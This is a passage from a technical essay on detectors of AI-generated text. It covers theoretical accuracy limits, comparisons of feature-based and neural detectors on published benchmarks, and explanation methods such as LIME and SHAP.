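| 200 | 6 | 99.75% | 80.3% |
| 400 | 12 | 99.9994% | 99.94% |

A detector's verdict can be justified without having a short explanation. If a teacher asked why a 200-token text was flagged, a completely accurate answer could still be useless to them because it would consist of 200 tiny reasons, one for each token.

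Real tokens would contribute different amounts. If 100 tokens contributed 0.5 each and the other 100 contributed −0.44 each, the total would again be 6. An explanation that listed the ten strongest signs of machine authorship would seem to cover 5 of the 6 points while omitting 44 points of evidence for a human author.

The score can also be divided among the words in more than one way. Suppose a model writes "delve into" ten times as often as people do, and neither ever writes "delve" without "into". A left-to-right calculation assigns the phrase's whole contribution to "delve", because "into" always follows it. A right-to-left calculation assigns some of it to "into" and the rest to "delve". The total is the same, so the score alone doesn't determine which word mattered more.

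### Could a few habits of style cover the evidence?

Perhaps the 200 small reasons amount to five or six larger ones, such as frequent lists of three or a summary at the end of every paragraph. Grouping the tokens doesn't change their total, so if a few such habits accounted for 5 of the 6 points, naming them would justify 99.3% confidence. Whether a short explanation exists therefore depends on how the evidence is distributed in actual texts.

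In experiments by Bakhtin and colleagues, the simplest detector gave every token a fixed weight and added up the weights. It was right 56% to 60% of the time, depending on the collection of texts, while a transformer reached 76% to 92%. A list of suspicious words would therefore have explained little of what the transformer had learned. The transformer may still have relied on easily described patterns in how words are arranged, which fixed weights can't capture. Most of the passages with the most machine-like scores contained one easily described pattern, repetition.

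However, changing a few entities, such as names, could reverse a detector's decision, which general habits of style would not explain. These passages all came from small language models of the time, and only 20 or 40 of the 160 tokens in each were machine-generated, so results may differ for text from current chatbots.

Even a short calculation may not correspond to anything with a name. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) assumes that a language model's vectors for human and machine texts each cluster around their own average direction, with the same spread. The log ratio then depends only on how far a text's vector points along the difference between the two averages. The verdict therefore depends on a single number, but the direction it is measured along is a list of unlabeled entries, like the weights in a classification layer.

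### A limit on every detector

Even the ideal detector can make mistakes, because people and machines may produce some of the same texts. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on accuracy that applies to every detector. The limit depends on the *total variation distance*, or TV, between machine and human text. TV is the largest gap, across all possible collections of texts, between the share of machine output that falls into a collection and the share of human writing that does. If one collection contains 70% of machine texts and 20% of human ones, and no other collection has a wider gap, TV is 0.5. TV is 0 when the two sources are identical and 1 when they never produce the same text.

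The texts that a detector flags are one such collection. At any threshold, therefore, the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. Applying this at every threshold gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At TV = 0.5 the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. Suppose half of the machine texts are ones no person would write, half of the human texts are ones no machine would write, and nobody can tell the remaining halves apart. Given a pair of one human and one machine text, a detector has to guess only when both come from the remaining halves, which happens a quarter of the time. Half of these guesses are wrong, so it ranks one pair in eight wrongly and the other 0.875 correctly.

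Even the best detector may not reach this upper limit on AUROC. A detector based on the likelihood ratio M(x) ÷ H(x) reaches it only for some pairs of sources, although Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) state in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that it always does. Suppose the only difference between the sources is that 75% of machine texts and 25% of human texts contain a certain phrase. TV is again 0.5, but the best possible AUROC is 0.75, which is below the limit. TV does determine the lowest possible error rate when human and machine texts are equally likely. Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, gives this rate as (1 − TV) ÷ 2, which is 25% in both examples.

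Strict thresholds require a much larger total variation (TV) distance between the distributions of human and machine text. A detector can catch 90% of machine texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones only if the TV distance is at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues' conclusion that detection will get harder assumes that more advanced language models write text closer to human writing. They first tested this assumption on artificial sequences of three tokens, for which they could calculate the total variation distance (TV) exactly, and found that larger networks came closer to the original source. Real text has far too many possible sequences for an exact calculation, so they sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups, replaced every token with its group, and compared the results for web text and GPT-2 output. The estimated distance fell as model size increased.

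However, merging tokens can only reduce the measured distances, so the true distances may have been much larger. A more capable model also does not necessarily imitate human writing more closely. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that if a model helps people write better, its text may differ from human writing for that reason.

### The reply about longer texts

Chakraborty and colleagues accept the limit but argue that it makes detection look harder than it is, because a detector can often use more than one sample. For example, a moderator who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. Unless human and machine text are exactly alike, small differences add up across independent samples, as they did across tokens. The TV between the two collections then approaches 1 as the collections grow, so enough samples will separate human from machine text.

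The number of samples needed grows as 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and machine text. When TV for one sample is 0.1, the formula gives about 370 samples for the upper bound on AUROC to reach 0.95. The best detector may fall short of that bound, so about 600 samples would be needed to guarantee that it reaches 0.95. At a TV of 0.05, both numbers are four times as large. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes this growth as exponential, but its formula is the same inverse square.

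Chakraborty and colleagues tested detectors on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, with machine text from models up to Llama 2, and found that AUROC rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as the detectors were given more text. In another test, a simple word-based classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it classified two samples together instead of one. A second independent sample would usually add less (AUROC would reach about 0.81 if the scores followed a bell curve), so the way the researchers built the pairs may have contributed to the gain.

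Sadasivan and colleagues object that independent samples are often unavailable. The sentences of an essay depend on each other, and a teacher can't ask a student to write the same assignment many times. Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem covers dependent samples but requires more of them. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) do not assume independence for machine text. They prove that in any long text by a language model, the average surprise per token (the negative log of its probability) approaches the average uncertainty of the model's predictions. Only a tiny fraction of grammatical texts have this property. But checking for it requires the probabilities assigned by the model that wrote the text, which an outsider may not have.

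Neither the limit nor the reply gives the total variation distance (TV) for any current model, so they can't establish whether a 500-word essay by one of today's chatbots is detectable. Zhou and colleagues note that the distributions of human and machine text are both unknown, and that machine text comes from a mixture of many models.

Measured error rates are more informative, because a detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate is a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) between the machine and human texts it is tested on. Pangram 4's published rates imply a TV of at least 0.996 between its machine texts and its human web pages. The two test sets may also differ in topic and format, and those differences would contribute to the TV.

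### Equal accuracy from different cues

Two detectors can be equally accurate and still rely on different cues. Suppose every machine text in a training set contains the word "moreover" and has sentences of similar length, while no human text has either trait. Three detectors start from a logit of −2.5 and add points for the two cues:

| | Points for "moreover" | Points for even sentences | Score for a person who writes "moreover" in uneven sentences |
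|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 5 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Detector B | 0 | 5 | 0.08 |
| Detector C | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.50 |

All three give identical scores to every training text and differ only in how they score the new writer. They therefore have the same training loss, and the random starting weights may determine which one training produces. This is consistent with the formula for the ideal score, which applies only to texts that can occur in the training mixture. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the ideal classifier doesn't need to be defined anywhere else.

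In a case close to this, Bakhtin and colleagues trained one detector on text from a convolutional network and another on text from a small transformer, using the same Wikipedia articles as the human text for both. Averaged over both kinds of machine text, the detectors were almost equally accurate, at 87.1% and 87.2%. But the first scored 92.9% on the convolutional network's text and 81.2% on the transformer's, while the second scored 86.5% and 87.9%. The detectors must have learned partly different things, though the evidence is indirect because their training texts also differed and the researchers did not identify the cues.

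An explanation of one detector may therefore not apply to machine writing in general. If a detector relies on "moreover", the word may separate human from machine text only in the data used to train it. To find out whether language models overuse the word, a developer would have to count it in many human and machine texts from other sources. Even if the models do overuse it, another equally accurate detector may ignore it.

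## Detectors built on named features, compared with neural ones

Two equally accurate neural detectors can rely on different cues, and their developers may never find out what those cues are. In a feature-based detector, the developers choose the cues, so we can name everything that goes into the score. But the detector can't respond to anything its developers didn't think to measure, and this often makes it less accurate.

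### Turning a text into numbers

Many of the measurements are simple. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) defines the type-token ratio as the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. The first-person rate is the number of words such as "I", "my" and "our" per 1,000 words. The paper also lists contractions and variation in sentence length. According to its list, machine text tends to have sentences of more even length, fewer first-person pronouns and fewer contractions than human writing.

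Measuring grammar takes an extra step, because a program must label each word with its part of speech (noun, verb, adjective and so on) before a second program can count the labels and their combinations. *Gram2Vec* (Zeng, Sclafani and Rambow, 2024) turns a document into a long list of the relative frequencies of such features, such as how often an adjective comes directly before a proper noun. *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (2025), which uses this list to judge whether two documents have the same author, found this pattern unusually often in a Star Wars story with phrases such as "vengeful Sith" and "fallen Master". Despite the feature's technical name, anyone can find the phrases in the story and check the count.

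The classifier is usually a logistic regression or a tree ensemble. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features, like the last layer of a neural detector. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the average sentence has more than 20 words, and each path through the tests ends in a classification. A random forest trains many trees on different random samples of the data and combines their predictions. XGBoost, another popular method, adds trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

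Some detectors measure word probabilities instead of style. GLTR, a tool from 2019, highlighted each word according to the probability a language model assigned it. Pudasaini and colleagues credit GLTR with showing that machine text relies heavily on high-probability words, and note that the highlighting helped people recognize such text. Readers of GLTR's output still had to decide for themselves whether a machine wrote the text. Ghostbuster, from 2023, automated that decision by running the text through a series of smaller language models and classifying it with a logistic regression on features of their output.

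Accuracy depends a good deal on which language model supplies the probabilities. *Assessing Classical Machine Learning and Transformer-based Approaches for Detecting AI-Generated Research Text* (Parimanoharan and Nawarathna, 2025) describes a study that tried several versions of GPT-2 for this kind of detection. A small version worked best on English texts, with 80.19% accuracy, while the largest worked best on Spanish ones, with 66.20%. A reader can see that the language model rated a word as likely, but the reason for that rating is as hard to trace as the reason for any other neural network's output.

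### One essay and three measurements

Suppose a logistic regression uses only three features. To put them on a common scale, the program subtracts the average value in the training texts and divides by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical text lies from that average. An essay of 400 words then gets these results, with invented weights:

| Feature | Training average | Standard deviation | This essay | Standardized value | Weight | Points |
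|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in sentence length (words) | 8 | 3 | 5 | −1.0 | −1.2 | +1.2 |
| First-person words per 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 5 | −1.5 | −0.6 | +0.9 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.54 | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

The detector also has a constant of −0.3, so the logit is −0.3 + 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2. The sigmoid function turns this into a score of 0.90.

An essay with average values on all three features would score 0.43. If we add the terms one at a time, the even sentences raise the score to 0.71, the shortage of first-person words raises it to 0.86, and the varied vocabulary raises it to 0.90. A different order would change how much the score rises at each step, but not the points for each feature.

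This explains the verdict completely and faithfully, and a teacher can use the explanation. If the assignment was a lab report in which students may not write "I", the low first-person rate is not evidence that a machine wrote the essay. Removing its 0.9 points lowers the logit to 1.3 and the score to 0.79, so a detector with a threshold of 0.8 would no longer flag the essay.

The teacher cannot tell from the calculation whether the weights are right, because even a familiar feature's weight reflects the texts used in training. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, use the same formula with 14 features. In their collection, the vocabulary of machine texts was on average two standard deviations more diverse than that of human texts. But earlier research cited in *Can Humans Detect AI?* found that language models tend to repeat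 words more than people do, which would give the type-token ratio a negative weight. The two findings concern different texts and models, and perhaps different measures of diversity.

### Where readability ends

With three unrelated features, each weight has a clear meaning, but the weights are no longer clear when features overlap. The 14 features include average sentence length and two readability formulas that give higher values to texts with longer sentences.

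In the extreme case, two features always have the same standardized value, *z*. Weights of 0.6 and 0.6 then contribute 1.2*z* in total, as do weights of 1.2 and 0, or of 3.2 and −2. Three detectors differing only in these weights would give every text the same score, but someone reading the weights of the last one would conclude that the second feature was a strong sign of human writing.

Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which partly determines how weight is split between two interchangeable features. An L2 penalty, on the squares of the weights, favors an even split. An L1 penalty, on their absolute values, is the same for weights of 0.6 and 0.6 as for 1.2 and 0. The explanation a writer receives may therefore depend on a technical choice that doesn't affect the score.

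Shan and colleagues measured each feature's importance by the size of its weight and by how much accuracy fell when they shuffled its values among the training texts and trained again. Several features had fairly large weights, but shuffling them made little difference, probably because other features carried much of the same information.

The number of features is another obstacle, since nobody can keep hundreds of weights in mind. An L1 penalty helps by setting many weights to exactly zero, but the remaining list can still be far too long to take in.

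Tree ensembles are even harder to explain. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained a random forest of 100 trees, each up to 10 questions deep, so a single verdict can involve 1,000 comparisons. A feature has no fixed weight in such a model, so long sentences may count toward machine authorship in one branch and against it in another. Researchers often use attribution methods such as SHAP to explain these ensembles, as they do with neural networks.

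Baidya and colleagues also built an XGBoost detector with more than 60 features, which they call "fully interpretable". That description applies at most to the inputs. One of the two most useful features was how much perplexity varied from sentence to sentence, relative to the average, and the detector has to run the text through a neural language model to calculate it.

Some features also mean little to the people whose writing a detector classifies. One example is the number of different part-of-speech 4-grams in an essay, which are runs of four labels such as determiner, adjective, noun, verb. A student told that an essay has too few can't tell which sentences were responsible or whether the number is unusual. Entropy, one of the two most consistent features in the study by Shan and colleagues, has a similar problem. It measures how evenly a text spreads its word use over its vocabulary,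 and few writers have any sense of this in their own work.

### The two kinds of detector on the same texts

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, October 2026) directly compares the two kinds of detector. The feature-based detector was a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on more than 930 gram2vec features, covering punctuation, parts of speech, word forms, sentence structure, function words, emojis and transition words. The neural detector was a fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with about 2 billion weights. The team trained both on the English training set of the COLING 2025 collection.

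| Test texts | F1, gram2vec | F1, Gemma | Machine texts caught, gram2vec | Machine texts caught, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLING development set | 77.9 | 98.0 | 36.2% | 98.9% |
| COLING dev-test set | 73.1 | 86.8 | 45.3% | 77.9% |
| COLING test set | 72.0 | 75.2 | 33.6% | 53.2% |
| RAID, without attacks | 73.5 | 89.3 | 43.6% | 74.9% |

The last two columns give the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 5%.

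Gemma leads by 20 points of F1 on the development set but by only 3 on the test set. Much of the change comes from how the contest's organizers, Wang and colleagues, assembled the data. They created the development set by randomly setting aside 30% of the texts they had gathered for training, so the development and training sets share sources, topics and language models. The test texts come from five other collections.

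A neural network can learn thousands of details that identify a source, but these help only while the source stays the same. Like Gemma, the organizers' own RoBERTa detector did much worse on the test set, where its macro-F1 fell to 73.4 from 95.9 on the development set. Counts of commas and function words capture fewer of these details, so gram2vec lost only 6 points, though it started from a much lower score.

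However, the near-tie in F1 is somewhat misleading. At the same false positive rate, Gemma still caught 53.2% of the machine texts in the test set, compared with 33.6% for gram2vec. Gemma's AUROC was also higher, at 0.856 against 0.777. Some of Gemma's loss of F1 may therefore come from a threshold that no longer suited the texts, which a developer could correct with a new sample of human writing.

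Feature-based detectors do not always catch up with neural ones on unfamiliar texts. RAID was also new to both detectors, and Gemma led by almost 16 points there. The dev-test result is harder to interpret because all the human texts in that test come from RAID and all the machine texts come from another collection. Any difference between the two collections could have helped or hurt either detector.

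On academic peer reviews, the gap nearly disappeared. Dugan and colleagues trained new versions of both detectors on human reviews and reviews by either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. Gemma had an F1 of 100 in both cases, and gram2vec scored 99.6 and 99.4. Even at a false positive rate of 1%, gram2vec detected at least 99.7% of the machine reviews.

When the two methods tie at the top of the scale, the test can't measure any advantage the neural detector might have. Dugan and colleagues suspect that the dataset contains spurious cues that make the task too easy. In another study of peer reviews, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Saha, Juneja and colleagues trained some classifiers on stylistic features and others on a neural network's vectors. Neither kind worked reliably on reviews by language models absent from its training data.

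### Studies that found features as good as networks

Several studies have reached a more favorable conclusion about simpler detectors. In *HULLMI*, one of the best known, Joshi, Pocker and colleagues (2024) state that traditional methods perform as well as modern neural detectors. Their traditional models use word counts rather than named features of style, and words common to many texts count for less. Each input is readable because it corresponds to a word, but there are thousands of inputs.

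Their main test used web texts and versions of them that GPT-3.5 had rephrased. On these texts, the neural detectors were ahead:

| Detector | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| T5 (neural) | 98% | 4% |
| RoBERTa (neural) | 95% | 5% |
| XGBoost on word counts | 91% | 10% |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 90% | 12% |
| Random forest on word counts | 85% | 22% |

An accuracy of 90% may sound close to 98%, but the logistic regression wrongly flagged three times as many human texts as T5 did.

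The claim of equal performance fits Joshi and colleagues' second test better. They collected 25 human texts, including recipes, tweets and film reviews, and had GPT-4o mini write 25 counterparts. RoBERTa got 46 of the 50 right, T5 got 44 and the logistic regression got 42. A small neural network that used the word counts also got 44. With so few texts, a detector that gets 44 right could have a true accuracy between about 76% and 94%, so the test can't establish that the methods are equal. The logistic regression also flagged 7 of the 25 human texts as machine-generated, while RoBERTa flagged 3.

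*A Lightweight Approach to Detection of AI-Generated Texts Using Stylometric Features* (Aityan, Claster and colleagues, 2025) describes NEULIF, a detector that uses 68 measurements of each text's style, including readability scores, sentence structure and word variety. On 1,997 essays it was 97% accurate, wrongly flagging 28 of the 997 written by humans and missing 37 of the 1,000 written by machines. A random forest reached about 95%.

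The NEULIF classifier that scored 97% is itself a neural network, with 2.2 million weights. It slides filters along the list of 68 features, combining three adjacent features at a time, although the order of the list has no linguistic meaning. Its decisions are therefore no easier to explain than those of any other network of its size, even though its inputs are named features.

NEULIF's test essays also came from the same Kaggle collection as its training essays, as Aityan and colleagues acknowledge. They did not train a transformer on those essays. They compared NEULIF with accuracies that other researchers reported for other datasets, so the comparison can't show which method is better. A detector's accuracy can differ between datasets, as in their own example of StyloAI, an earlier feature-based detector that reached 98% on a collection of fewer than 200 texts and 81% on one of 55,677.

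Baidya and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training both kinds of detector on the same answers to questions. They matched human and machine answers to within 20% in length so that detectors could not rely on length. Five fine-tuned transformers each had an AUROC of at least 0.994 on texts like their training data, and an XGBoost detector with more than 60 features matched them. A logistic regression on 22 features reached about 0.97, but its AUROC fell to 0.67 on another collection with a different generator.

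A detector with enough named features and a flexible way of combining them can match a transformer on familiar texts. The tree ensemble did so with a language model among its inputs, but the version whose calculation a teacher could follow did not.

### Generated text and edited text

Many people ask a chatbot to improve a draft rather than write one. Feature-based and neural detectors appear to have different strengths on these edited texts. Shan and colleagues collected about 5,000 human texts and 40,000 machine-generated ones. They also had three language models edit human texts, with edits ranging from correcting the grammar to changing the tone, which produced 273,420 edited versions.

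They compared their 14-feature logistic regression with EditLens, a neural model that estimates how much AI editing a text contains. According to Saha and colleagues, it is the model that Pangram sells as version 3.0. The table gives the AUROC for the larger of the two EditLens models tested, a fine-tuned Llama:

| Detector | Human or generated? | Edited or generated? | Human or edited? |
|---|---|---|---|
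| 14 features | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| EditLens | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Average of the two scores | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The features were better at separating edited text from generated text, and EditLens was better at detecting that a model had edited a text. The middle column would matter most to a school that allows help with grammar but not ghostwriting.

The features do well there because editing did not make human texts more like generated ones. Generated texts had a more diverse vocabulary and higher entropy than human texts, whereas editing raised vocabulary diversity only slightly and lowered entropy. Editing mainly reduced lexical density, the share of content words rather than function words such as "of" and "the".

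That effect was large and consistent when Shan and colleagues compared each edited text with its original, but a detector doesn't have the original. Writers differ in lexical density, so an edited text by one writer may look like an unedited text by another. This probably explains why the features did so much worse in the last column.

The comparison favors the features in one respect, because Shan and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression on texts from their own collection to tell edited texts from generated ones. For EditLens, they used a single score on its existing scale for all three questions. A neural network trained specifically to tell edited texts from generated ones might have performed as well as the features.

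Averaging the scores did not always help either. For the question in the last column, the combination did worse than EditLens alone.

Detection with the 14 features was also less accurate for some newer language models. When the researchers trained and tested on one generator at a time, accuracy was above 92% for seven of the eight open models, but only 79.5% for GPT-OSS 120B and 78.6% for GPT-5.4 mini.

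### Adding features to a neural detector

If the two methods pick up different signals, a developer can combine them. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) describes one way to do this. The researchers started with 62 measurements and kept the 30 most closely related to the labels in the training set. A small network gives each of the 30 a weight, which can change from text to text, and turns the weighted values into a vector of 128 numbers. The detector joins this vector to one from a transformer, and a final network turns the combination into a score.

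Each detector was trained on ChatGPT's answers and given one threshold, which was kept for M4, a collection with five kinds of text and eight generators. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of human and machine texts classified correctly. Adding the features to BERT, a transformer from 2018, raised balanced accuracy on M4 from 79.6% to 81.9%.

The average improved because the features made the detector less likely to flag human texts, which is good for honest writers. When the reported results are weighted by the number of texts in each group, the share of human texts passed rose from about 86% to 93%, while the share of machine texts caught fell from about 75% to 73%. The detector caught only 13% of the Llama texts.

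The best version used DeBERTa, a newer transformer, and reached 86.0% balanced accuracy over all the M4 texts. It caught 90.6% of machine texts but also flagged 18.6% of human ones. The main tables include no DeBERTa detector without the added features, so the higher accuracy may come largely from the better transformer. Leaving out one category of features at a time lowered balanced accuracy by 0.79 to 1.65 points, while results varied by about 1 point between training runs that differed only in random starting values.

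*Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (2026) feeds a neural model's prediction, along with the linguistic measurements, into a tree ensemble or small network. In the COLING contest, the fourth-placed English entry similarly combined fine-tuned language models with linguistic features. The three entries ranked above it used no linguistic features, according to Wang and colleagues' descriptions.

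Adding named features, such as sentence length, to a neural detector does not make its decisions interpretable, because the final network mixes those features with hundreds of unlabeled numbers. A high weight on sentence length doesn't show how much sentence length affected the verdict.

*Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* describes a method that calculates a readable similarity score from gram2vec features, then adds a separate correction from a neural network. In one example the readable score was 0.09 and the correction was 0.29, for a total of 0.38. Since this was below 0.5, the verdict was that the documents had different authors. A reader can at least see how much of the result is unexplained, in this case about three quarters.

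Dugan and colleagues take yet another route and build a detector from features that they find inside a neural network.

### The case for readable models, and the accuracy objection

Rudin wants institutions to use readable models for any decision that can seriously harm someone. She calls the best-known objection, that readable models must be less accurate, a myth. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, simple and complex models often perform about equally well.

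Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the score for estimating the risk of reoffending. It uses more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm called CORELS found a model with just three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses
- anyone with more than three earlier offenses

For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS.

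To produce models this short, the training procedure has to minimize the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for every rule. If the penalty is 0.01, the procedure adds another rule only when that reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best solution can take a lot of computation, though CORELS needed less than a minute for the Florida data.

Readable models can also improve accuracy indirectly. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which led to much larger gains.

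Another of Rudin's arguments applies directly to the teacher with the lab report. People often know something that a model leaves out, and they can adjust for it only if they know what the model includes. COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this.

Research on other data offers some support for the view that readable models sacrifice little accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 tasks from drug research, in which readable models were only slightly less accurate. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the most accurate black box had an AUROC of 0.917, while a readable model that adds up one curve per input reached 0.900. Contrary to Rudin, that paper concludes that users could keep the black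 box's extra accuracy and lose little insight, because explanations of the black box could reproduce most of its predictions.

The data in all the studies Rudin discusses already consisted of meaningful measurements, whereas essays do not. On the COLING development set, gram2vec and Gemma differed by 20 points of F1, rather than one or two. The objection that interpretable models are less accurate is therefore much stronger for text detection than for the cases Rudin discusses.

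How much the lost accuracy matters depends on which errors it causes. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, of which 100 are machine-written, and sets both detectors to a false positive rate of 5%. Each would wrongly flag 45 of the 900 essays written by students. At the rates measured on RAID, gram2vec, the readable detector, would catch 44 of the machine-written essays, and Gemma, the neural one, would catch 75. About half of gram2vec's flags would therefore be wrong, compared with 37.5% of Gemma's. Both error rates are too high to justify punishing a student because of a flag alone.

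Rudin proposes that nobody use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. In most of these results, no readable model is as accurate as the neural detector, so this rule would not stop a school from using one. A weaker proposal fits better here: anyone who introduces a black box would have to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then judge whether the difference in accuracy on their own kind of text justifies using a model they can't read.

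### Data, computing power and contesting a verdict

Feature-based detectors have far fewer parameters to learn. A logistic regression with 14 features has 15, including the constant, so a few thousand texts are enough to estimate them fairly well. Fine-tuning Gemma adjusts a model with about 2 billion parameters. But a neural detector does much of its learning in pretraining, so a shortage of labelled texts doesn't necessarily favor feature-based detectors. Parimanoharan and Nawarathna ran a fairly small study, using 250 pairs of human and GPT-3.5 abstracts and later a labelled set of 10,000 texts. A fine-tuned DistilBERT did better than a logistic regression that used words and parts of speech as features, and a vote among the three best models didn't beat DistilBERT.

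Detectors built on named features save computing, but the savings are easy to exaggerate. NEULIF's network takes up about 25 megabytes and its random forest 10.6, and the system usually needs less than a tenth of a second per text on an ordinary processor. Aityan and colleagues describe these models as orders of magnitude smaller than typical transformer ensembles. However, NEULIF's network is only about ten times smaller than DistilBERT, a compact transformer with about 66 million weights, which take up some 264 megabytes at four bytes each. The advantage shrinks further if one of the features is perplexity, because the detector then has to run a language model as well.

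A very short model can take a long time to find, even when it is quick to use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the smallest models took much longer to train.

The clearest advantage of a small feature-based detector is that a writer it flags can check and dispute the result. The writer can repeat the measurements and look for mistakes, such as a quotation counted as the writer's own prose. They can also compare the measurements with those from their older essays, or argue that a weight doesn't apply to their kind of text, as when a detector measures the use of "I" in a lab report, where the word is banned. A writer who has only a score of 0.90 from a neural detector can't do any of this directly.

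This openness also helps people evade detection. In the three-feature example, raising the essay's first-person words from 2 to 8 would bring the rate up to average and the score down to 0.79. Rudin responds to this kind of worry by arguing that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so people who raise their credit score should have become better borrowers. That argument doesn't apply to detectors, because adding six first-person words lowers the score without changing who wrote the essay.

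## Experiments that explain a detector from the outside

When a neural detector flags a text, the writer can look for the reason by editing the text and seeing how the score changes, since the detector's weights won't make the reason clear. If an essay scores 0.90 in full and 0.40 without its second paragraph, something in that paragraph probably contributed to the flag.

Several explanation methods automate experiments of this kind. They need only a detector's inputs and outputs, so they work even when a company keeps its network secret. Two of them, LIME and SHAP, are attribution methods that give each word a number. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, 2024) found eight earlier papers that tried to explain detectors, seven of which used SHAP. Schoenegger also applied a third method, Anchors, which produces if-then rules.

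### LIME and the neighborhood of a text

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near a single input. For a text detector, it works like this:

1. Make many copies of the text, and remove a random selection of words from each.
2. Run the detector on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, with higher weights for copies that are closer to the original.
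4. Fit a linear model that predicts the detector's scores from the words still present, using only a limited number of words (ten by default).

The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. If "delve" has a coefficient of 0.2, the detector scored copies containing the word about 0.2 higher than otherwise similar copies without it.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of the posts it hadn't trained on. But the words LIME listed for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a shortcut that couldn't be seen from its accuracy.

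### SHAP and the division of credit

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Applied to a detector, SHAP divides the difference between a text's score and a baseline among the text's words or phrases. The baseline is the detector's expected score when none of those words or phrases are known.

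Imagine adding the parts of a text one at a time and noting how much the score changes at each step. The effect of a part depends on which others are already there, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. The credit for part *i*, called its Shapley value, is

φᵢ = the sum, over all sets S of other parts, of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

M is the number of parts in the text, |S| is the number of parts in S, and f(S) is the detector's score when only the parts in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before *i*.

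Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive way to assign credit to the parts of a text that meets three conditions. The credits must sum to the difference between the score and the baseline, and a missing part must get no credit. If the model changes so that a part adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other parts, its credit must not fall.

For a linear model with independent inputs, SHAP credits each input with its weight times its difference from the average. The three-feature detector in the previous section calculated its points the same way, so SHAP would add nothing to that explanation.

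Shapley values usually cannot be calculated exactly for a neural detector, because a text of 100 words has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of present and missing words, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Programs approximate the values instead. Kernel SHAP fits a linear model to altered copies of the text, as LIME does, but weights the copies so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. The Partition Explainer reduces the computation by dividing the text into groups of words and giving credit to whole groups.

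### Two phrases, four detectors

Suppose a detector's score depends on two stock phrases. It gives 0.1 to a text with neither phrase, 0.2 to a text with only one, and 0.9 to a text with both.

SHAP explains the score of 0.9 by averaging each phrase's gain over the two orders in which the phrases can be added. Whichever phrase is added first raises the score from 0.1 to 0.2, a gain of 0.1, and the other then raises it to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. Each phrase therefore gets a credit of 0.4, and together the credits account for the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

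The arithmetic is correct, but it hides the fact that the phrases hardly matter except as a pair. The score for a text with one phrase cancels out of the average, so detectors that behave very differently can get the same explanation:

| Detector | Neither phrase | Either one | Both | SHAP credit for each phrase | Change if the writer deletes one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: needs the pair | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.7 |
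| B: adds the phrases up | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| C: needs only one | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| D: higher with only one | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.05 |

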